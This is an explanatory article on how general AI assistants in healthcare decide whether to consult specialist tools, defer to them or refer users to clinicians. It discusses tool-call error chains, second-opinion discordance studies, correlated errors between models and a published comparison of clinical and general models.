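# When a general AI assistant should consult a specialist tool, defer to it, or send the user to a person

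## The choices an assistant has, and how tools are connected to it

A generalist assistant is an AI system that answers questions on any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. A specialist tool does one narrow job, such as computing a risk score, looking up a drug or labelling an image. Developers now connect specialist tools to generalist assistants, so many questions require a decision about whether the assistant should answer from its model alone or consult another source first. General practitioners have long made a similar decision many times a day, when they choose whether to treat a patient, phone a specialist or refer the patient.

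### One question, four responses

Suppose a man is prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a chest infection. He asks an assistant, "I've been given clarithromycin. Is it safe with my other medicines?" He already takes simvastatin for his cholesterol, so the right answer is no. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin. The simvastatin then builds up and sometimes damages muscle, which can cause kidney failure. The US labels for both drugs rule out the combination.

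The assistant can answer alone from what its model learned in training, which would probably work for a pair this well known. It can consult, which means fetching the current label and weighing it alongside everything else in the conversation. It can defer, which means running the pair through an interaction checker and adopting the result in place of its own judgment. Or it can hand over by telling him to ring his pharmacist before the first dose.

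Consulting and deferring look the same from outside because both involve calling a tool. They differ only when the tool and the model disagree, since an assistant that is only consulting can still reject the tool's answer. Sending the user to a person can be combined with any of the other choices. Here the best response is probably to look up the two drugs together, warn him, and still send him to the pharmacist, because somebody has to arrange a different antibiotic. If the assistant doesn't know he takes simvastatin, it should first ask what other drugs he takes.

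### Where the decision sits

Most often the model itself decides when to use a tool. The developer trains it to produce, where useful, a short structured request for a tool instead of a reply, and supplies a list of the available tools with the conversation. Anthropic's *NPI Registry*, the page for a link between Claude and the US register of healthcare providers, lists three tools: npi_lookup, npi_search and npi_validate. Anthropic's *CMS Coverage* lists eight for the rules on what Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, will pay for. This arrangement is flexible because nobody has to write down when to use each tool, but it relies on the model recognising when it needs help. A model that is confidently wrong about a drug is unlikely to look it up.

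A router is a separate component that decides which model or tool handles a message. Google's Gemini for healthcare uses one to send simple administrative tasks to fast, cheap models and complex clinical work to stronger ones (Constantin, 2026, *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’*). ChatGPT also uses one to switch sensitive messages between models. An advantage of routers is that developers can test them on their own. But a router typically sorts a message before any model has tried to answer it, so it could misjudge the man's question, which looks easy.

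The developer can also write a fixed rule. For example, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT asks permission by default before it uses a person's connected medical records, and a user can make it use them by typing @Health. Fixed rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they miss cases their author didn't foresee. The rule "run an interaction check whenever a message names two drugs" would miss the man's message, which names only one.

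Real products combine these layers and leave part of the decision to the user. The first version of ChatGPT's health feature sat in a separate space that people had to open to get its full benefit. OpenAI found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside that space. Some of those were about recipes, and the figure doesn't measure how many answers the health records would have changed. Still, a tool that people must remember to open will miss many of the questions it was meant for, and OpenAI dropped the requirement. Microsoft, by contrast, isolates Copilot Health conversations from ordinary Copilot for privacy, so ordinary Copilot answers health questions without the health record.

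### One tool call, from message to answer

Suppose the man's assistant can access his medical record and DailyMed, the US government's collection of current drug labels. An error can occur at every step of using them.

1. The man writes his message. He names the new drug and none of the old ones, and he may not think of a herbal remedy as a medicine at all.
2. The assistant fetches his medication list. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient stops taking it. The opposite gap is worse here. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* concedes that the network behind its record search leaves out some providers, and if one of those prescribed the simvastatin, the list won't show it.
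3. The model, a router or a rule settles whether to call the tool. A question that should have gone to a specialist or a person and did not is a missed consultation. It is hard to find afterwards, because the log contains no call to inspect.
4. The model writes the call, which consists of the function's name and the inputs, here a label search for "clarithromycin". A slip to azithromycin, a related antibiotic, would bring back a real label with a much milder warning.
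5. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search. The server may time out or hold an old version. An empty result is the nasty case, since "I found no interaction" and "I found no label" can look the same by the next step.
6. The software pastes the result into the text that the model is working from. A label is long, and DailyMed doesn't check interactions by itself, so the model has to match the label's warnings to the man's list. If the list has Zocor, a brand name, the model must connect it to simvastatin. It may also reject a correct result, or accept a wrong one.
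7. The model writes the answer. Severity tends to leak out here: "do not combine" can turn into "mention this to your doctor".

Small failure rates add up over a chain like this. If each of the seven steps went right 98% of the time, independently, and no later step caught an earlier mistake, the whole chain would go right about 87% of the time (0.98 to the seventh power). The 98% is made up, and in practice later steps do catch some mistakes, but a builder who measures only the quality of the database still leaves the other six steps unmeasured.

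We have some evidence on how whole chains perform. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated the answers ChatGPT gave to clinical questions using five connected public sources. The share with "good" or better accuracy ran from 93.2% for Medicare coverage rules to 98.6% for DailyMed. OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own product, and its announcement gives no score for the same model with the sources disconnected. A builder most needs to know the number of repairs (wrong answers that the tool made right) and harmful flips (right answers that it made wrong), and nobody can count either without that comparison.

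Besides calling named functions, an assistant can use a tool by operating its screen interface. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes agents that click and type through the software a clinic already has, for example to copy details from a patient's record into an insurer's portal and request an MRI scan. This works with systems that offer no functions to call, but it replaces steps 4 and 5 with a long series of clicks, any of which can land in the wrong field. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes a test task in which the agent drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions for a child's caregiver and left them unsent until a clinician signed off. I think waiting for sign-off matters more than the clicking for preventing a wrong dose from reaching a child.

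### Four kinds of specialist

Calculators and databases always give the same output for the same input, so nearly all the risk lies in wrong inputs and outdated entries. For example, doctors estimate how fast the kidneys clear a drug with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in milligrams per decilitre). An 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 gets a result of 42 millilitres a minute, low enough that some drugs need a smaller dose. If the assistant enters his weight in pounds, 132, the calculator returns 92 and his kidneys look healthy. Similarly, databases such as DailyMed and RxNorm, the US catalogue of standard drug names, return the entry they hold even if it is out of date.

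Narrow trained predictors learn one task from labelled examples. A typical one takes a photograph of a mole and returns a probability of melanoma. Such a classifier will usually return a number for any picture, even one that doesn't show skin, whereas a database can return no result.

Reference assistants retrieve passages from a body of literature and write an answer from them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, answers exclusively from the company's curated clinical database. The company says that closing the tool off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination (fluent invention by a language model), according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare, a gen AI workspace*. That claim is too strong, because even with a closed library the model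 can misread a good passage or apply it to the wrong patient. The citations help because a clinician can check them.

Human professionals are slower and cost more, but a pharmacist can ask the man what else he takes, phone the prescriber and get the antibiotic changed. An assistant can refer the user to a person in a single sentence of advice, or it can give more practical help. Copilot Health, for example, searches live US directories for clinicians by specialty, location, language and insurance (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Copilot Health*).

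A patient's record supplies facts about the case but no independent opinion on the question, so it belongs to none of these kinds. This distinction is useful when reading product announcements.

### What current products connect to

For hospitals, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced two links on 1 September. One brings in patient records from Epic, a large US supplier of health record software. The other reaches nine official public sources, including DailyMed, RxNorm, ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, the index of biomedical research. The Epic link is read-only, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*, so ChatGPT cannot write a mistake into a patient's chart through it. On 16 November OpenAI added more than 20 plugins, add-on links to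 other companies' software. Many of them, as listed by Pennic, handle scheduling, claims, billing codes or data transfer. UpToDate Expert AI comes closest to a second opinion on a drug.

Anthropic had already connected Claude to the Medicare coverage database, the provider register, PubMed and ICD-10, the standard list of diagnosis codes, in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Google released a preview of Gemini for healthcare on 10 November. It reads records from Epic and its competitor Oracle Health, cites a source for each answer and, like the ChatGPT link, cannot change a chart. In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Kurian (2026) argues that "a general AI model is not enough" when records, coverage policies and evidence sit in separate systems. Kurian runs Google Cloud and is selling the connections, but the man with the unlisted simvastatin is a fair example of the problem.

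Patients get a different set of links:

- Microsoft announced Copilot Health on 12 March 2026 with a waitlist, and has since opened a preview to US subscribers of Microsoft 365. It takes in records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, data from over 50 kinds of wearable device, and lab results from the testing company Function. It also shows answer cards by Harvard Health.
- Google released its Health Coach, which runs on Gemini, from 19 May. US users can sync their medical records with it.
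- OpenAI began to roll out Health in ChatGPT to US adults on 23 July, on free and paid plans, with links to Apple Health and supported medical records.
- Claude's paying Pro and Max users have been able to connect official records from athenahealth, another record supplier, since 2 November, according to Pennic (2026), in *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude*.

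Most of these links carry facts about the patient, so the assistant still has to make the judgment. It is a little odd that OpenAI offers its public data plugin to organisations and individual clinicians, while the launch of Health in ChatGPT mentions no drug database. The man at home can connect his own medication list, but he depends on the model's memory or a web search for the drug label.

Epic plans to add connections in 2027 that let outside agents call into its software and its own agents call out. Which tasks outside agents may perform, who controls access and who pays are all under discussion (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Anthropic's health lead, Syed Mohiuddin, said in an interview that AI can already help with administrative work, but that acting for patients requires more complete records and stronger validation (Deans, 2026,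 *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*).

### Scoring an opinion

An invented example can illustrate the few statistical terms needed for validation. A hospital collects 1,000 pairs of medicines from its patients' medication lists and asks a panel of pharmacists which pairs are dangerous. The panel's answers are the reference standard, meaning the scorers treat them as the truth. The hospital then runs an interaction checker on the same pairs.

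| | Panel: dangerous | Panel: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Checker warns | 45 | 95 |
| Checker clears | 5 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the checker catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. The chance that a particular warning is right is much lower, about 32% (45 of 140 warnings), because harmless pairs are much more common than dangerous ones.

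Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If the checker attached "90% sure" to each of its 140 warnings, it would be badly calibrated, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. An assistant that trusted the stated confidence would defer to the checker far too readily.

Errors in the reference standard carry over into all of these figures. If the pharmacists settled doubtful pairs by looking them up in the database the checker uses, the checker would be marked correct even where that database is wrong. Surgical findings or months of follow-up are a more reliable standard, but they aren't available for most questions people ask an assistant. For those, scorers rely on a panel of experts, who may disagree.

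## Estimating what a second opinion is worth: how often medical opinions differ

Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published scores how many answers its connected sources corrected and how many they made worse. Medicine has far more data on how second opinions change answers, because hospitals have compared first and second opinions for decades. The usual measure is the discordance rate, the share of cases in which two opinions differ. A difference counts as major when it could change treatment or outcome.

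Published rates of disagreement vary widely. Mayo Clinic compared the first and final diagnoses of 286 patients referred by primary care clinicians to its general internal medicine division. The final diagnosis confirmed the first in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and replaced it in 21%. By contrast, *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital re-examined tissue samples from 6,171 cases diagnosed elsewhere and changed the diagnosis in 86, or 1.4%.

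How often second opinions differ from first ones depends heavily on which patients get a second opinion, what the researchers count as a difference, and the specialty. Readers therefore can't conclude from the Mayo figures alone that first diagnoses are hardly ever right, or from the Johns Hopkins figure alone that second opinions are hardly worth paying for.

### Who gets a second opinion

Clinicians sent patients to Mayo when they wanted help, so the sample leaves out everyone whose diagnosis looked obvious. A 21% replacement rate among puzzling cases doesn't mean 21% of primary care diagnoses are wrong.

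Lurkin, Ducimetière and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiological evaluation of concordance between initial diagnosis and central pathology review*, measured this selection effect in sarcomas, rare cancers of bone and soft tissue with more than 50 subtypes. Two sarcoma experts re-examined the tumours of 366 patients, drawn from new cases gathered over one year across the Rhône-Alpes region of France. The first pathologist had requested a second opinion in 188 cases, and the experts reviewed the other 178 only because of the study. The researchers classed a case as having no concordance if the experts switched the diagnosis between benign and malignant or named a different type of tumour. This happened in 28.2% of the requested reviews and 9.6% of the others.

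The pathologists' doubts were informative, since the cases they asked about were three times as likely to have a badly wrong diagnosis. Part of the gap may come from the mix of tumours, as the control group had more of the kinds that specific marker tests can identify. But 17 of the 70 cases with no concordance were in the control group. Those 17 would ordinarily have been missed consultations, and a study of requested reviews alone would not have found them. Similarly, a builder who examines only the questions on which an assistant called a tool will not find those on which it should have called one but didn't.

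How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis also varies with who asks for it. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites a study of 684 men with prostate cancer in which the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when a urologist had asked for it and in 25.0% when the patient had.

Disagreement rates are much lower where review is routine. At the Philippine General Hospital, pathologists must show a colleague every biopsy with a malignant or borderline result, along with rare and odd-looking cases, before they release the report. Solivas and Diwa, in *Rate of Diagnostic Change in Surgical Pathology Reports*, counted 5,377 such reviews. The colleague disagreed in 3.1%, and the diagnosis changed in 2.0%. They cite Middleton and colleagues (2014), who found disagreement in 25% of 2,718 outside cases reviewed by subspecialists at a Texas hospital.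 The Philippine reviewers could see whose diagnosis they were checking, and Solivas and Diwa suspect that peer pressure made some of them more likely to agree.

### What counts as a difference

Johns Hopkins Hospital re-reads the slides of patients who come to it for treatment, whether or not anyone doubts the diagnosis. This is part of why its rate of changed diagnoses is low. The rate is also low because *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* counted a changed diagnosis only if it led to a major change in treatment or prognosis, and left out changes to a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks) or stage (how far it has spread).

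Among the French sarcomas, 46% of first diagnoses differed from the experts' in some way. That falls to 27% if we leave out the 68 cases in which only the grade differed. Often the first pathologist had left out the grade rather than misjudged it.

In gynaecology, the Johns Hopkins team found changed diagnoses in 5.1% of cases. *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* reports 6.9% major and 26.6% minor discrepancies among 259 patients. Cianfrini, d'Amati and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking certainty*, found 34.5% major and 18.5% minor discrepancies in 319 consecutive cases sent to a senior pathologist in Rome, and full agreement in only 47%. They counted changes of grade as major. They acknowledge that other hospitals probably sent them the difficult or disputed cases, and 36 of the consultations involved legal concerns. Their report of a clinical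 impact in 175 cases is hard to credit, because only 169 cases had any discrepancy, and 59 of those discrepancies were minor, which by definition means they were not expected to affect treatment.

Reported rates also depend on the denominator. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion themselves. Its abstract reports a potential for major impact in "up to 58% of cases". That figure comes from a lung cancer study in which 53 of 91 discrepancies could have had a major impact. Divided by the study's 188 patients, those 53 give a rate of 28%, which is the figure Jahanzeb gives. Elsewhere in the review, second opinions confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%, which is probably a better guide to what a patient seeking a second opinion can expect.

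### Differences between specialties

The rate varies by specialty even within one hospital using one definition. At Johns Hopkins, it ranged from zero for endocrine glands to 9.5% for serosal surfaces, the linings of the chest and abdomen.

Disagreement rates vary similarly in radiology. *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations* reports meaningful changes in 17% of 358 scans. For head and neck cancer, *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that the second opinion changed the stage in 56% of cases and management in 38%. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* describes two larger comparisons. Zan and colleagues found clinically important discrepancies in 7.7% of 7,465 brain and spine studies, and Dudley and colleagues found disagreements between reports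 for 41% of 396 patients referred to cancer surgeons.

Specialists don't always do better than generalists. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes a study by Cascade (2001) of 485,661 chest X-rays. Chest radiologists and other radiologists had the same overall rate of incorrect diagnoses, although the other radiologists made more mistakes that seemed obvious. The reviewers warn that the study may be biased in several ways. Still, chest X-rays are routine work for any radiologist, and a specialist has less to add on a task the generalist does all the time.

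### Whether the change is an improvement

Someone building an assistant wants to know how often a second opinion improves treatment, but a discordance rate counts every change, helpful or not. Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) tried to separate improvements from other changes in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York reviewed the records of 120 patients who had come there for a second opinion, 30 for each of four types of cancer. They judged that the second opinion led to a beneficial change of treatment for 42 patients, made no meaningful difference for 76 and left two worse off. The share who benefited ranged from 23% for colorectal cancer and myeloma to 57% for head and neck cancer.

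In 29 of the 42 cases, the diagnosis stayed the same and only the treatment changed, so a study that compared only diagnoses would have missed most of the benefit. The most common improvement was less treatment: 21 patients avoided surgery or had a smaller operation, while six had surgery added or extended. The centre's own doctors judged the improvements by estimating the likely outcome for a typical patient, without following up the actual patients, so 42 may be too high. Comparing the two opinions would also miss harm caused by delay. One of the two patients who did worse received no new advice, but the tumour bled while treatment waited for the second opinion, and the patient needed a transfusion.

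A second doctor can also recommend treatment the patient may not need. In a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer that Jahanzeb cites, urologists recommended surgery to 71% at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including men with low-risk disease, which often needs only monitoring.

When two radiology readings disagreed and researchers could check them against a definitive diagnosis, the second was more accurate in 84% of Zan's cases and 94% of Dudley's. If the 84% held for all of Zan's disagreements, the second reading would correct the first on about 6.5 of every 100 scans and wrongly overturn it on about 1.2.

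### What a disagreement rate can and cannot show

Suppose a generalist assistant gets 85% of a set of yes/no questions right, a specialist tool gets 90% right, and they disagree on 15%. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Out of 100 questions, the specialist gets 5 more right than the generalist, so it must be right on 10 of the 15 disagreements and the generalist on 5. Both are right on 80 of the remaining questions and wrong on 5.

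| Out of 100 questions | Specialist right | Specialist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist right | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Generalist wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An assistant that always defers makes 10 repairs and 5 harmful flips, for a net gain of 5 points. A perfect arbiter, which picks the right answer whenever the two differ, gains 10 points and reaches 95% accuracy. On the last 5 questions, both systems give the same wrong answer. Comparing answers can't reveal these shared errors, because the systems also agree on the 80 questions they both get right. When the two agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time (5 in 85).

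In general, if the generalist's accuracy is *g*, the specialist's is *s* and the disagreement rate is *d*, then on yes/no questions:

- the specialist alone is right in (*d* + *s* − *g*)/2 of cases
- the generalist alone is right in (*d* − *s* + *g*)/2
- both are wrong in 1 − (*g* + *s* + *d*)/2

If we know only that the two systems disagreed on 15 cases, we can conclude that they made at least 15 errors between them, but not which system made them. If the generalist had 90% accuracy and the specialist 85%, they would still disagree on 15% of cases, and always deferring to the specialist would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points. Many of the medical studies have a related weakness. The sarcoma study, for example, treated the experts' final diagnosis as the truth, so it could not record a case in which the experts made the diagnosis worse.

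With these two accuracies, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, and a low rate is not reassuring. At 5%, the two systems share 10 errors and the generalist is never right when the specialist is wrong, so even perfect arbitration does no better than deferring to the specialist. At 25% they share no errors, and a perfect arbiter would get every question right. Given two equally accurate specialists, a builder should therefore prefer the one that disagrees with the generalist more often, provided there is a decent way to settle the disagreements.

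Most questions to an assistant have more than two possible answers, so both systems can be wrong and still disagree. Suppose that happens in 3 of the 15 disagreements. The specialist alone is then right in 8.5 cases and the generalist alone in 3.5. Perfect arbitration gains only 8.5 points, because neither system has the right answer to those 3 questions. The disagreement is still a warning, which a good assistant could use to look further or send the user to a person.

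### How often AI systems share their errors

If the errors in the example were independent, both systems would be wrong on only 1.5% of questions (15% × 10%). The actual 5% implies that their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for this:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

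Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, ρ is about 0.33.

Correlations of that size are common between language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

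Random picking is a weak baseline because people and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. A comparison with people is more informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

The best recent medical evidence is Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*. They gave 32 real cases, nearly all with images, to seven assistants, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All seven failed the same 11 cases. They all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and a majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. But doctors picked the cases because they expected the models to fail them, a selection effect much like the one at Mayo. No system passed more than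 a quarter of the cases. At those pass rates, seven systems with fully independent errors would still all have failed about 6 of the 32. The 11 shared failures are more than independent errors would produce, but the excess is smaller than the raw count suggests. It is more worrying that the systems so often chose the same wrong answer.

Adding more models helps less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. By a standard formula, a panel of *k* members is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 2.2 for these nine models. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item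 in 1,000. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

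Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, generalizes the perfect-arbiter argument into a limit on accuracy. A router or a vote can only return an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Across 67 models, that share was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems. This was only 17 problems, and someone should check them by hand because a wrong answer key would look the same as a shared error. On an easier mix of questions, perfect selection among 15 models would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model, but none of the routers Chen tried gained more than about half a point.

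Pairing models from different companies had little effect on shared errors in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. A fall in correlation of this size has only a small effect on shared errors. In the 85% and 90% example, it would cut them from 5.4% to 4.3%, and choosing a more accurate specialist would often help more.

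### Finding some of the hidden errors

Asking more questions can expose some errors that a single comparison misses. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and this can be shown without knowing the right answer. A builder could do the same with "these drugs are safe together" and "these drugs are dangerous together". The check misses any pair of models that consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, which is probably how a confident shared mistake about a drug would look.

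Another approach is to challenge the agreed answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from one small model to each question in a medical exam set. All eight agreed in 746 cases, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The researchers then retrieved evidence against the agreed answer and asked again. Across their tests, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change. Eight samples from one model are also far less independent than answers from separate systems, so the 13.4% error rate shouldn't be read as typical of two separate systems.

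### What carries over from doctors to AI systems

The arithmetic and the selection effects apply unchanged to AI systems, but the medical rates don't, partly because a human second opinion usually brings new evidence. The French experts redid the tumour stains, and 131 of the 366 patients had genetic tests. Full agreement was about as common with the genetic tests as without them, so the tests may not explain the disagreements. A tool that fetches a current drug label also brings new evidence. A second language model that reads the same message can add only what it learned in training, and much of that may come from the same text the first model was trained on.

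Human reviewers usually see the first opinion too, which tends to reduce disagreement. The French experts received the original report with each sample. In Dutch interviews that Jahanzeb summarises, cancer doctors admitted to leaving out minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. Seeing a first opinion doesn't affect a calculator, but it can influence a language model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. That result comes from only 58 cases, analysed after the fact, but the influence is easy to guard against. When the specialist is a language model, the assistant should send it the question and the facts without its own draft answer.

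Some evidence suggests that people make more useful second readers than models do. Amoei and colleagues cite Zöller and colleagues (2025), who compared doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from other models' errors. Doctors' and models' errors still aren't independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson (1986) found a similar problem in software when they tested 27 separately written versions of one program, which failed together far more often than chance predicted.

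Measuring shared errors takes many checked cases. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Even then, the estimate is based on only 15 shared errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.5%. A builder with a few hundred test questions can estimate fairly well how often two systems disagree, but only very roughly how often they are both wrong on the same question.

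## Checking that the specialist is better on the question at hand

As the worked example showed, always deferring to a specialist helps only if the specialist is more accurate than the general assistant. A builder therefore needs to know which system is better before deciding when to defer, and a label such as "clinical AI" isn't enough to establish that. In June 2026, two research groups published tests comparing the same clinical assistant with general models from the same three companies. One group found that the general models gave better answers, while the other found that the clinical assistant did.

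### The result that favoured the general models

OpenEvidence is a reference assistant that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It is free to US clinicians and earns money from advertising. It had 703,265 monthly users by June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. On 12 June *Nature Medicine* published a three-stage study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, most of them at the hospital system NYU Langone Health. The study compared two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

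The first stage used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of health conversations, and three language models scored the answers against HealthBench's checklists by voting. The third used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Three from a group of twelve US clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without being told which system had written it. This stage also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

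TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores for the first two stages. The third-stage scores come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies.

| | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
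| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models did better than the clinical tools at every stage, although on MedQA Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. In the third stage, which is the most persuasive, all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which did no better than a free search summary. The clinicians agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though their marks rarely differed by more than one point. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than any single mark.

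The averages also don't show that the two tools have different weaknesses. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers in the clinicians' notes on low-scoring answers. UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models. If every refusal got the lowest possible mark, which is the most favourable assumption for UpToDate, the answers it did give would average about 3.7, level with the general models. This matters to a builder because an assistant can fall back on its own answer when a tool refuses, so a tool that either answers well or declines is more useful inside an assistant than its average suggests.

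The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts, but with only 100 questions it was unlikely to detect one. A system that gives no harmful answers to 100 questions could still give them about 3% of the time. The notes on low-scoring answers are less reassuring than the formal test, since 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety information concerned OpenEvidence and only two concerned Gemini. But the notes were optional, and the authors created the categories afterwards.

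### The objections

The most common objection is contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. In an interview in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Daniel Nadler, who runs OpenEvidence, argues that the study compared models trained on the test with one whose makers chose not to train it that way. Another objection is that OpenAI wrote HealthBench and also makes GPT-5.2, which scored highest on it. In the first version of the paper, an OpenAI model also did all the grading, which one of the two anonymous reviewers called circular. The same reviewer wrote "We are being played by the tech companies" even after a panel of three models replaced the single grader.

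The authors' main reply was the third stage, which they added after the first version because the reviewers asked for clinicians' judgments and the editor asked them to deal with contamination. Nobody had published the NYU questions, so no model could have memorised them, and the general models still did better. The authors agreed to treat this stage as their primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. The new stage answers the contamination objection fairly well, but treating HealthBench as supplementary means that its impressive-looking gaps should carry little weight.

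The public benchmarks have a less obvious timing problem. The *Peer Review File* shows that the researchers ran the general models in February 2026. They had tested OpenEvidence on the MedQA and HealthBench questions in September 2025 and UpToDate in November, and they tested both tools again in February only on the NYU questions. The first two columns of the table therefore compare general models with clinical tools as they were three to five months earlier.

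The reviewers also objected to how the researchers asked the questions. The researchers queried the general models through an API, a connection that lets one program query another. The clinical tools offered no public API, so the researchers typed every question into a web page, where hidden instructions and length limits may affect the answer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that this matters in *First, do NOHARM*. They tested several clinical products both ways, and manual entry scored lower every time, although the two rounds took place on different dates. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that clinicians actually use the web page. That answers the objection well for a hospital buying subscriptions, but poorly for a builder who plans to connect the tool through an API.

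Each question was also sent as a single message and got a single reply. Reference tools are designed for looking things up, often over several searches, and a system that would have asked the user a useful question gets no credit for it in a single-turn test.

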